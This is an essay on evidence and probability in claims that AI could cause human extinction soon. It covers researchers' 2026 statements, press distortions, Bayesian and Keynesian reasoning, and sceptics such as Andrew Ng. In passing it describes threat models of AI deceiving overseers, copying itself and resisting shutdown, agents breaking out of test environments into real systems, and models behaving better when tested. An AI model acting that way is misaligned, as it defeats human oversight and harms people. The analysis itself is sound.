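# Near-term extinction risk from AI: weak evidence and low probability

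## What is claimed about AI and human extinction by a given date

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that AI systems, or people using them, caused the death of every human being. Debate about superhuman AI goes back to online forums of the 1990s (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), and leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of catastrophe for years. The debate reached a mass audience in September 2026, after people at the companies building the most capable systems wrote publicly that extinction could come within a few years or a decade. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng say that nothing supports this prediction.

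### The posts of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, wrote in a thread on X that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, four months earlier from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which developers feed it enormous amounts of text, images and code. He accused both of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo reproduced parts of the thread in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

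Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the probability at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided, then commented in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their work might lead to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". On timing, he wrote that this "could happen in the next few years".

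All three used terms from their field. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work; nobody has built it. *Alignment* is the attempt to make an AI system do what its developers intend, and *misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims they did not intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Existential catastrophe* includes both human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over the future, even if people survive. *P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, though speakers differ on which catastrophe they mean and by when.

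The worry that connects these terms is roughly that developers could build a superintelligence they cannot control. Developers train AI systems instead of programming them directly, and according to Marks, their methods can nudge a system towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. Meanwhile, companies are giving these systems more and more work, including building the next systems. If AI began to improve AI faster than people could follow (recursive self-improvement), the result might be a superintelligence whose aims nobody had managed to check, and which could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist a shutdown. *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, in Tom's Guide, gives the example of a system that very competently pursues a broad environmental goal after its makers failed to specify everything else that people value. Without hating anyone, such a system might kill people as a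 means to its goal or as a side effect, perhaps with a biological weapon or by wrecking water and power supplies. Researchers also fear that people will use powerful AI as a weapon, which could happen without any misalignment.

### What each statement commits its speaker to

Coxon's best-known sentence is about what "the people building AI" believe, namely that it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both believe this, because the sentence gives no probability. There is some evidence that people inside the companies hold this view. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view common among her peers. But "the people building AI" is probably too broad. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI,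 in a post that was otherwise full of alarm, wrote that he did not know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction". Coxon also complained in the same thread that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in IBTimes Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). It is hard to see how those people could earnestly believe that their work might kill everyone within a few years.

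He explained his view more fully in interviews, where he made it conditional. In the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he accepted the label "doomer" if it means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing". He also mentioned earlier dates, but for events other than extinction. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic describe the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", which he explained as the period when the companies decide humanity's fate; the deaths, if they came, could come later. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he said on CNN, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at the necessary level.

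Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Leaving before the shares vested makes it harder to dismiss his post as marketing for Anthropic and is evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about what AI will do.

Only Hubinger gave a number. In his reply, he used "we really do earnestly believe" to report a group's view and "I personally think" to give his own estimate. He put the probability of extinction, in the strict sense, by about September 2036 at "more than 10%", which could mean 11% or 50%. He showed no calculation. In a follow-up, which IBTimes Australia quoted in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he rated the risk from current models as "low" and said his concern was "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement".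 His estimate therefore concerns systems that do not exist yet, and he must be guessing both whether they will arrive in time and how they will behave.

Marks described the harm more loosely and gave the nearest date. His parenthesis, "or similarly bad outcomes", widens the event from extinction to something close to existential catastrophe. "The next few years" could mean two years or six. He gave no probability, and it is unclear whether "this could happen" is his own claim or part of what he says developers believe. His reasons included the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems, but he did not explain how such incidents would lead to everyone's death.

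None of the three reported a finding. Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, asks readers of such warnings to check whether the speaker is describing an experiment, extending a trend or giving a personal estimate of probability. The posts contain one personal estimate, from Hubinger, and many statements about what colleagues think.

### How "could" became a deadline

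Within days, reporters and headline writers had altered nearly every part of these statements, starting with the dates. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), opened by saying that three researchers were warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade". Only Coxon had given that date. Hubinger had spoken of the *next* decade, meaning ten years from now, and Marks of a few years. The Los Angeles Times made the same mistake in the summary above its article, which applies the chance of more than 10% to "this decade", but the article itself gives Hubinger's wording correctly.

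The two phrases sound alike, but they refer to dates almost six years apart, which can change the probability a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% risk over ten years is spread evenly. September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 43% of that period, so the risk by then would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or a little over 4%. Hubinger did not say which years he thinks are most dangerous, so nobody can work out his figure for 2030 from his figure for 2036. It could be far below 10% or nearly as high as his ten-year estimate.

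Other outlets moved the date in the opposite direction. Aaron Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year timeframe to Coxon, and the headline converted it into a calendar year. The headline also called Coxon a safety researcher, though he had worked on pretraining. The headline of Eric Italiano's *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (2026) went on to say that the labs believe AI "Can 'Kill Us All' By 2030". Coxon had written "could", whereas "can" suggests that AI already has this ability. Read strictly, "by 2030" also sets the deadline a year before the end of the decade, since most people would count 2030 as the decade's last year.

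The probability changed as well. Leanne Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, presented Hubinger's lower bound of 10% as a point estimate, and the article's summary added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in his post. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omitted the ten-year period and applied the percentage to "could". Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a chance that it becomes able to, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does.

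TechCentral.ie wrote that Hubinger and Marks had supported Coxon's "predictions", but in the sentence it had just quoted, Coxon was describing what other people believed. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that a safety expert had predicted the end of humanity for 2030. By 24 September, Davila Montenegro thought it necessary to argue that extinction within four years is not "established science". He was right, but Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had not said that it was.

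### Why p(doom) figures cannot be lined up

Hubinger's estimate also led reporters to revisit older estimates. The table lists those Axios collected in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, with the event as Axios described it.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
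| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | "A catastrophic outcome"; on another occasion, 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | About 20% | "P(doom)", not defined | None given |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "P(doom)", not defined | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "P(doom)", not defined | None given |

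These people appear to disagree almost completely, but the figures alone do not show how much they actually disagree, because they may be answering different questions. Some of the disagreement is no doubt real. LeCun and Yampolskiy would probably still disagree if the terms were defined.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person's probability of extinction can't be higher than their probability of existential catastrophe by the same date. Their probability of an event by 2030 also can't be higher than their probability of it by 2036, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2036. A person's figure for a broad event with no deadline therefore sets an upper limit on their figure for extinction by 2030, but no lower limit. Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly" would be compatible with a 20% chance of extinction by 2030, or a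 0.1% chance.

A single forecaster's p(doom) can be much higher than her probability of extinction by a given date. For example, she might think that there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at any time, that one in four such catastrophes would kill everyone, and that one in five of those extinctions would happen before the end of 2030. Her p(doom) would be 20%, but her probability of extinction by the end of 2030 would be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 1%. If the two figures were attributed to different people, they would look like a twentyfold disagreement.

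Another difficulty is that some forecasts are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". This is a grave forecast, but he didn't say how likely that condition was, and the death of most people would still leave survivors. He was describing an existential catastrophe, and his forecast gives no probability of extinction by any date.

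Even after a speaker has fixed the event, the date and the conditions, there remains the matter of where the number came from. Hinton has been frank about it. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN, in a remark that Axios set beside his own 10–20%. He went on guessing all the same: on 9 September he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate for human extinction, as Zeteo noted. There is no contradiction in that, since a person can hold a best guess and know that little stands behind it. In public argument, though, the size of the number and the quality of what stands behind it tend to collapse into each other, and people who dispute extinction by a given date slide between four different statements:

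1. Extinction by that date is *established*.
2. It is *supported but uncertain*.
3. It is *unsupported*: nobody has given good evidence for it, whether or not it is true.
4. It is *negligible*: the risk is so small, given the stakes and the cost of reducing it, that it warrants no action.

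## How weak evidence differs from low probability

People often judge both that extinction by 2030 is unsupported and that its probability is negligible, because most unsupported claims turn out to be false, but neither judgement implies the other. A hospital with records of a million routine operations might put the risk of death at 1 in 10,000 and have excellent evidence for the figure. A surgeon about to attempt an operation that nobody has performed before might give the same figure as a guess. A single death would barely change the hospital's estimate, but it would give the surgeon reason to raise theirs sharply.

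### The weight of an argument

The usual starting point is a chapter of the economist John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. Keynes held that the probability of a claim depends on the balance between the evidence for it and the evidence against it. He called the total amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of the argument. New evidence can make a claim less probable, but in his view it always adds weight. He loosely compared weight to the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability to the difference.

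His illustration was a pair of urns, each holding 100 balls. Somebody has counted 50 white and 50 black balls into one of them. Nobody knows the mix in the other, and there is no reason to expect more of one colour than of the other. A person about to draw a ball should give white a probability of 50% in either case, but she bases that figure on a count for the first urn and only on her equal ignorance about both colours for the second.

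Suppose she draws ten balls from either urn, putting each one back, and eight are white. With the counted urn, this result is slightly unusual, but the chance that the next ball is white is still 50%. With the unknown urn, if she began by treating every possible mix as equally likely, the chance rises to about 75% (Laplace's rule of succession gives (8 + 1) / (10 + 2)). A probability with a lot of evidence behind it tends to change little when more comes in, and the philosopher James Joyce (2005), in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence*, treats this stability as the main sign of weight.

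Joyce also distinguishes the weight of evidence from how specific it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of learning that a coin lands heads two times in three, or only that it lands heads at least two times in three. It adds that evidence can be evenly balanced because there is hardly any of it, or because there is plenty and it conflicts. An expert may be unsure in either case, but more research of the same kind would probably help only when evidence is scarce.

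Keynes concluded that a claim and its denial always have the same weight, because any evidence that bears on one bears equally on the other. If the evidence about extinction by 2030 is thin, the evidence about humanity's survival past 2030 is equally thin, because it is the same evidence. Pointing out that the evidence is thin therefore doesn't show which outcome is more likely, whether a sceptic is objecting to warnings of extinction or a worried person is objecting to the sceptic's reassurances.

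Keynes denied that a heavier argument is more likely to be right. If 50% is the correct probability of drawing a white ball given what the person knows about each urn, it is equally correct for both. He also denied that more evidence must narrow the range of likely answers. A historian may be fairly sure that a letter dates from about 1605, and then find a watermark that leaves only 1605 and 1690 as possibilities. Her estimate is now more spread out, even though she has more evidence.

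However, Keynes described weight in two different ways, once as a balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance, and once as the amount of relevant evidence. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, discusses the economist Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence can show people that they know less than they thought. Suppose researchers found that an AI model behaved better whenever it recognised a test. They would have learned something relevant, but they would also have to trust their earlier test results less. Whether the weight of their argument has gone up or down depends on which of Keynes's descriptions one uses. In ordinary usage it has surely gone down, which a count of published studies would not show.

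### When a missing sign counts against a claim

A claim can lack evidence because nobody has looked, or because people have looked and found nothing. Only the second is a reason to doubt the claim, and sometimes a very weak one. Failing to find a sign counts against a claim only to the extent that people were more likely to find that sign if the claim were true than if it were false.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, lets us calculate this. Suppose a claim has a starting probability of 5%, and a sign has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true and 950 are false. The sign fails to appear for 5 of the true ones (10% of 50) and 665 of the false ones (70% of 950). Only 5 of the 670 claims without the sign are therefore true, so the sign's absence lowers the probability from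 5% to about 0.7%.

Now suppose the sign has only a 40% chance of appearing if the claim is true, and still 30% if it is false. It fails to appear for 30 of the true claims and 665 of the false ones. If we look and find nothing, the probability that the claim is true is 30 out of 695, or about 4.3%, so the search has changed the probability very little.

Using a *likelihood ratio* gives the same results. This ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A starting probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the strongly expected sign does not appear, the ratio is 10% / 70%, or one seventh, and the new odds are 1 to 133. The table adds two cases that also start from 5%.

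| Chance of the sign if the claim is true | Chance of the sign if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio of not seeing it | Probability after not seeing it | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.7% | 13.6% |
| 40% | 30% | 0.86 | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 4.9% | 51% |

In the bottom row, the sign is rare even if the claim is true, but much rarer if it is false. Seeing it would make the claim about as likely as not, but failing to find it would barely change the probability. Elliott Sober (2009) gives an example involving fossils in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*. Finding a fossil intermediate between two living species supports the view that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one counts against that view, but usually very little, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of the fossils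 that exist. Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net with holes too wide to hold small fish. The net will catch no small fish whether or not the lake contains any, so catching none is not evidence either way.

Weak evidence from several missing signs can add up. Suppose each of five independent signs has a 40% chance of appearing if a hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If none appeared, a 5% probability that the hypothesis is true would fall to about 2.4%. But independence is a strong assumption. Five tests that a company runs on the same model with similar methods may provide little more evidence than one test.

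In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that probability does not capture how scientists use missing evidence. On the standard view, as he describes it, absence counts when people had good reason to expect the evidence. He points out that researchers in the sciences of the deep past seldom have such reason, yet still appeal to absence. He thinks they are justified because the appeal gives them a framework for investigating other assumptions connected with the hypothesis. This seems right as an account of how research proceeds, but it doesn't change the result of the comparative rule, on which the absence of a weakly expected sign does not make a claim much less probable.

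The arithmetic also depends on how accurate the percentages are. Doctors can measure how often a test comes back positive in patients with and without a disease, but nobody can measure how often a given warning sign precedes extinction by AI, so someone has to estimate both percentages by judging how the disaster would unfold. Some observations are easy to judge. No AI system has exterminated a human population, but nobody should expect that to have happened by October 2026 even if disaster is coming in 2029, since the fear concerns systems more capable than any that exist. The observation is about equally likely whether or not disaster is coming, so the ratio is close to 1 and the observation can be set aside. Harder cases depend on which signs should appear before the disaster. If someone says that no advance sign would ever appear, a failed search for signs can't count against the prediction,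 but a successful search can't support it either. This is part of the reason for Andrew Ng's remark about proving a negative.

### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

If nobody has offered good evidence for a claim, its probability stays at the *prior*, the probability it had before any evidence. The question is then how high the prior should be. For the unknown urn it was 50%, by the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle worked there because white and black were alike in every respect that mattered.

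"AI kills everyone by the end of 2030" and "AI does not kill everyone by the end of 2030" are not alike in this way. People could frame many other frightening claims about a comet, a new plague or a prophet's chosen date in the same two-sided form. Someone who gave ten independent claims of this kind a probability of 50% each would have to be 99.9% sure that at least one would come true.

Few people give a risk a 50% probability just because they know nothing about it, but milder versions of this mistake are common. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge, crater-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and feels that 99% confidence in safety would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or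 0.007%, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. titotal calls this "humility bias". Ed's modesty about what he knows stops him from giving a very low probability to anything he knows nothing about.

Ignorance does not justify a tiny probability either. titotal contrasts questions about risk with a question about the population of Tanzania, where even an uninformed person can rule out ten people and 20 billion. A small probability has no such floor. It could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion, so an uninformed guess could be off by a factor of a million. A sceptic who says "one in a billion" because extinction sounds absurd has done no better than Ed, and the sceptic's error could do more harm if anyone relied on it.

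### Detailed claims and the way the options are divided

A better reason to begin with a low probability for extinction by 2030 is that the claim is specific. As with the p(doom) figures, adding detail to a claim or moving its date earlier can never make it more probable, however strong or weak the evidence is.

Davila Montenegro writes that extinction by 2030 would require more than dangerous capabilities existing by then. People would also have to deploy those capabilities, the capabilities would have to defeat the safeguards, and the result would have to be human extinction, all by the same date. The whole scenario can't be more probable than its least probable part. He also warns against simply multiplying guessed probabilities for the parts, because the uncertainties may be connected.

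This rule only sets an upper limit on a claim's probability, and that limit may be high. If someone has good reasons to expect superintelligence by 2028, and to expect it to be lethal soon afterwards, adding "by the end of 2030" to their prediction would lower its probability very little. The rule also can't be used to compare two claims when neither contains the other. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise that is accurate to the minute is far more probable than the vague claim that some government will fall tomorrow.

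Dividing probability equally among the possible outcomes doesn't give a fair prior, because the result depends on how the outcomes are listed, even when the evidence is the same. If the list is "extinction by 2030" and "no extinction", extinction gets 50%. If the list is extinction by 2030, a disaster with survivors, permanent loss of control without mass death, a stall in AI progress, and continued progress without disaster, extinction gets 20%. If the list has one option for extinction in each decade of the next thousand years and another for "never", extinction by 2030 gets about 1%.

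A sceptic can describe extinction in such detail that it becomes one option among thousands. Someone who is worried can reply that survival is the detailed claim. On this view, a superintelligence could have any of countless aims, and few of them would leave room for people, so a good outcome would need many things to go right. Counting options can't settle who is correct, because the count depends on whether one lists possible aims, dates or steps.

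Calling an unsupported claim improbable requires some reason beyond the fact that nobody has given evidence for it. Background knowledge can supply that reason and justify a low prior. People know that confident predictions of world-changing events by a particular year have mostly failed, and that killing every human being would be much harder than killing most of them. They also know something about how fast large technical projects move. Someone who calls a claim improbable on these grounds is relying on general evidence, which other people can examine and dispute.

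### Human survival as evidence

The most obvious piece of background knowledge is that humanity is still here, which is informative about old dangers. *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could be. If that risk had been 1 in 87,000 each year, humanity would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting so long. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been less than one in a million. The paper concludes that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

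That reasoning does not apply to superintelligence, because no superintelligence existed in those 200,000 years. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone in 2029 and someone who thinks it never will would both have predicted that people would be alive in October 2026, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are evidence about the danger from systems like those people have used in that time, but only weak evidence about the danger from far more capable systems.

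A sceptic could widen the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate a frequency, to include new technologies in general. Suppose that people have greatly feared 30 technologies and that none of them killed everyone. Laplace's rule would then give the next one a chance of 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is hardly reassuring. If the count were 300, the chance would be about 0.3%. If the class included only machines that could outthink people, there would be no past cases at all. The historical record is the same each time, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class.

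Even a large and relevant set of data may tell us little about events far more extreme than those it records. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks became rarer at a steady rate as the number of deaths rose. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously. The attacks in the data range in size over three factors of ten, and the trend has to be extended over another seven. A very slight downward bend in the trend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. A similar count of deaths from AI would probably also give a very low figure, but it would describe present technology. In Keynes's terms, such data carry a good deal of weight on ordinary attacks and very little on extinction,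 so the number of data points is a poor guide to how much anyone knows.

### A range in place of one number

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a single number is the wrong way to express a guess. Keynes doubted that people could put a number on the probability of every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. *Imprecise probability* instead represents a person's belief by a set of probabilities.

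The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise opinions that are consistent with the evidence, and the whole committee represents the person's state of belief. Every member gives the counted urn 50%. One member gives the unknown urn 10%, another gives it 90%, and others give it values in between. The two urns, which had the same single probability, now have different ranges. When evidence arrives, each member revises by Bayes' theorem. If a committee's range for a claim ran from 1% to 20%, and the strongly expected sign from the earlier example (90% likely if the claim is true, 30% if it is false) did not appear, the range would fall to about 0.14% to 3.4%.

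Part of the case for this approach comes from how people bet. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more probable than blue, and the second suggests the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both. They seem to prefer known odds. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) uses such cases to criticize standard Bayesian theory for ignoring the weight of evidence in choice, since the theory treats two options alike if they have the same probabilities and payoffs. Keynes had the same worry but could not think of a clear example, and not everyone accepts Ellsberg's. The encyclopedia notes that some experiments found the pattern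 less often than its fame suggests, and that people may simply suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the urn.

Imprecise probability has its own problems. One is that a person who begins in complete ignorance, with a range from 0% to 100%, can never learn. Whatever the evidence, some starting probabilities in the range are so close to 0% or 100% that it barely moves them, so the range stays as wide as before. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. The usual reply is that nobody should start with the full range. That is reasonable, but somebody then has to choose the ends of a narrower range, which requires precise numbers again.

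A stranger result is *dilation*, in which learning something makes a range wider. Roger White, a philosopher, asks the reader to imagine a fair coin and a statement about which they know nothing. Someone who knows whether the statement is true paints over the coin to hide which side is heads, then writes the statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with the statement facing up, so it landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Before the toss, every committee member gave heads 50%. Now each member gives heads the same probability as the statement, and the range for heads has spread from exactly 50% to everything between 0% and 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up. White finds it absurd that such apparently useless information could have this effect. Defenders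 answer that each member has revised correctly, and that their disagreement about the statement has spread to the coin.

It is also unclear how someone should act on a range of probabilities. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse, so anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5. But if a person's probability for heads ranges from 0% to 100%, her expected result from each bet alone ranges from a loss of 10 to a gain of 15, so she may refuse both and give up a sure profit. Elga concluded that probabilities should be precise. Critics pointed out that some rules for deciding with ranges forbid her to refuse both bets, which Elga acknowledged in an erratum, though those rules have awkward results in other cases.

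Dilation also shows that the width of a range does not measure weight of evidence. Before anyone had tossed the coin, its symmetry alone made the range for heads as narrow as possible, and the range widened as evidence came in. Ranges can also be narrow for worse reasons. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's guess of 5% might spread until most of a community gives about the same figure. A committee drawn from that community would give a narrow range based on almost no evidence. For public argument about AI, a range still seems better than a single figure, because a speaker who says "between 0.1% and 10%" at least acknowledges uncertainty that "1%" would hide. But the speaker also has to explain what the range is based on.

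### Reporting the two quantities apart

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", and IPCC authors place a finding on it by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far the studies agree.

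Separating confidence from likelihood lets the IPCC mention an alarming possibility without endorsing or dismissing it. In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, it wrote that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It attached "low confidence" to that projection because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets collapse. But the IPCC usually gives a likelihood only when confidence is fairly high, so its practice is less helpful when people want a number for a claim and the evidence is poor.

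Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argue that the term "confidence" is too vague, and divide it into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate is likely to shift with new information. In a survey experiment, they found that each of these had its own effect on how national security professionals judged a high-stakes decision. In another, people with little forecasting experience could tell the three apart when making political predictions. The division is useful because the three can vary independently. For example, reasonable people may agree closely on an estimate that new information will soon overturn.

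In the claim that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", the word "could" stands in for both the probability and the strength of the evidence, without specifying either. Someone who wanted to specify both might write: "I put the chance that AI kills every human being by the end of 2030 at 2%. My confidence is low because no one has built the kind of system I am worried about, informed people give answers from far below 1% to above 10%, and my figure could change several-fold within a year." The 2% is only an example. Another person could change it to 0.01% and keep the rest of the wording. The two would then agree about the state of the evidence but differ by a factor of 200 about the risk.

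When the forecast is stated this way, calling extinction by 2030 unsupported is a comment on the confidence behind the estimate. Someone who calls it negligible is commenting on the 2% itself, and needs to argue either that the number should be much smaller or that even a 2% risk would not be worth reducing. Davila Montenegro asks that a credible forecast explain which observations would change it, so a speaker who says "my figure could change several-fold within a year" should also say what would change it. If the speaker can name a result that would cut the 2% to 0.5%, and another that would raise it to 8%, other people can look for them.

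## How Andrew Ng and other sceptics have framed the dispute

Andrew Ng is probably the best-known sceptic about extinction from AI. He helped start Google's deep-learning research group, Google Brain, co-founded the online education company Coursera, and later became chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese search company Baidu. He has argued against fears of an AI catastrophe since at least 2015, but his arguments have changed. Some concern the quality of the evidence, and others the likelihood of extinction.

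### What Ng has argued since 2015

Ng's most famous line comes from a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". In a written answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that nobody had landed on Mars yet.

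The comparison is about timing, since Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. His main evidence was that translation software had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. In an online forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), a commenter noted that Ng had picked a problem that would obviously be absurd to work on now. The comparison therefore persuades only someone who already agrees that dangerous AI is just as remote.

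In 2017 Andrew Ng told Stanford GSB that hype about "evil AI" was hiding a more serious issue, the loss of jobs. In 2023 Sam Altman and hundreds of other executives and researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and war. Ng wrote on Twitter that he was "struggling to see" how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that it brought other risks, including bias and concentrated power, and asked his followers for arguments on either side, as Fox Business reported in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*.

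Ng set out his case most fully that December, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He told the senators that he had spoken with many of the leading people worried about extinction and still did not see "any plausible path" to it. Most of their arguments, he wrote, amounted to "it could happen", and he could not prove that it couldn't. He nevertheless called the risk of an AI takeover "vanishingly small", after a calculation he described as hypothetical put it at 1 in 10 million over a century. His reasons for reassurance had changed since 2015, when he had pointed to how poorly machines learned. He now wrote that advanced systems were "smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law.

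Andrew Ng wrote *The Psychology of AI Doom* for the Halloween 2024 issue of his newsletter, *The Batch*, about why well-informed people hold a view he considers unrealistic. After Coxon's resignation, he told Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026 that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that a "wave of PR" had started up again, according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. At a summit in New Delhi in October, he again accused companies of hyping fear and compared making AI safe to making aeroplanes safe (NDTV Profit, 2026).

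These statements contain five claims, which differ in what they are about.

| Ng's claim | When he made it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown how AI would cause extinction | 2015, 2023 | Quality of the evidence |
| Nobody can prove a negative | 2023 | Who has to supply evidence |
| The risk is vanishingly small | 2023 | Probability |
| Companies and others profit from fear | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Trustworthiness of the people giving warnings |
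| Developers can make AI safe by repeated engineering, as in aviation | 2026 | Whether people will be able to correct failures |

### Who gains from the fear

In New Delhi, Ng said companies might exaggerate the danger to gain publicity, to convince investors that their technology must be powerful, and to encourage governments to restrict the free models that compete with expensive ones. In his Senate statement he also accused non-profits of raising funds to fight "phantoms", and individuals of profiting from speaker fees. In his 2024 letter he added a psychological explanation, in which someone gives a mild warning, enjoys the attention, says something stronger, and then feels obliged to stay consistent.

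Other sceptics agree with at least part of this. The investor Steve Eisman told CNBC that AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and want to "manufacture a crisis" that will bring regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said more cautiously that some of the alarm could be marketing before the companies go public. The technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe its own future.

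In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison makes the AI companies look ridiculous, but it also exposes a difficulty for the view that their warnings are marketing, since Ford would lose customers. Fear helps to sell AI only if investors take danger as a sign of power, which Ng thinks they do.

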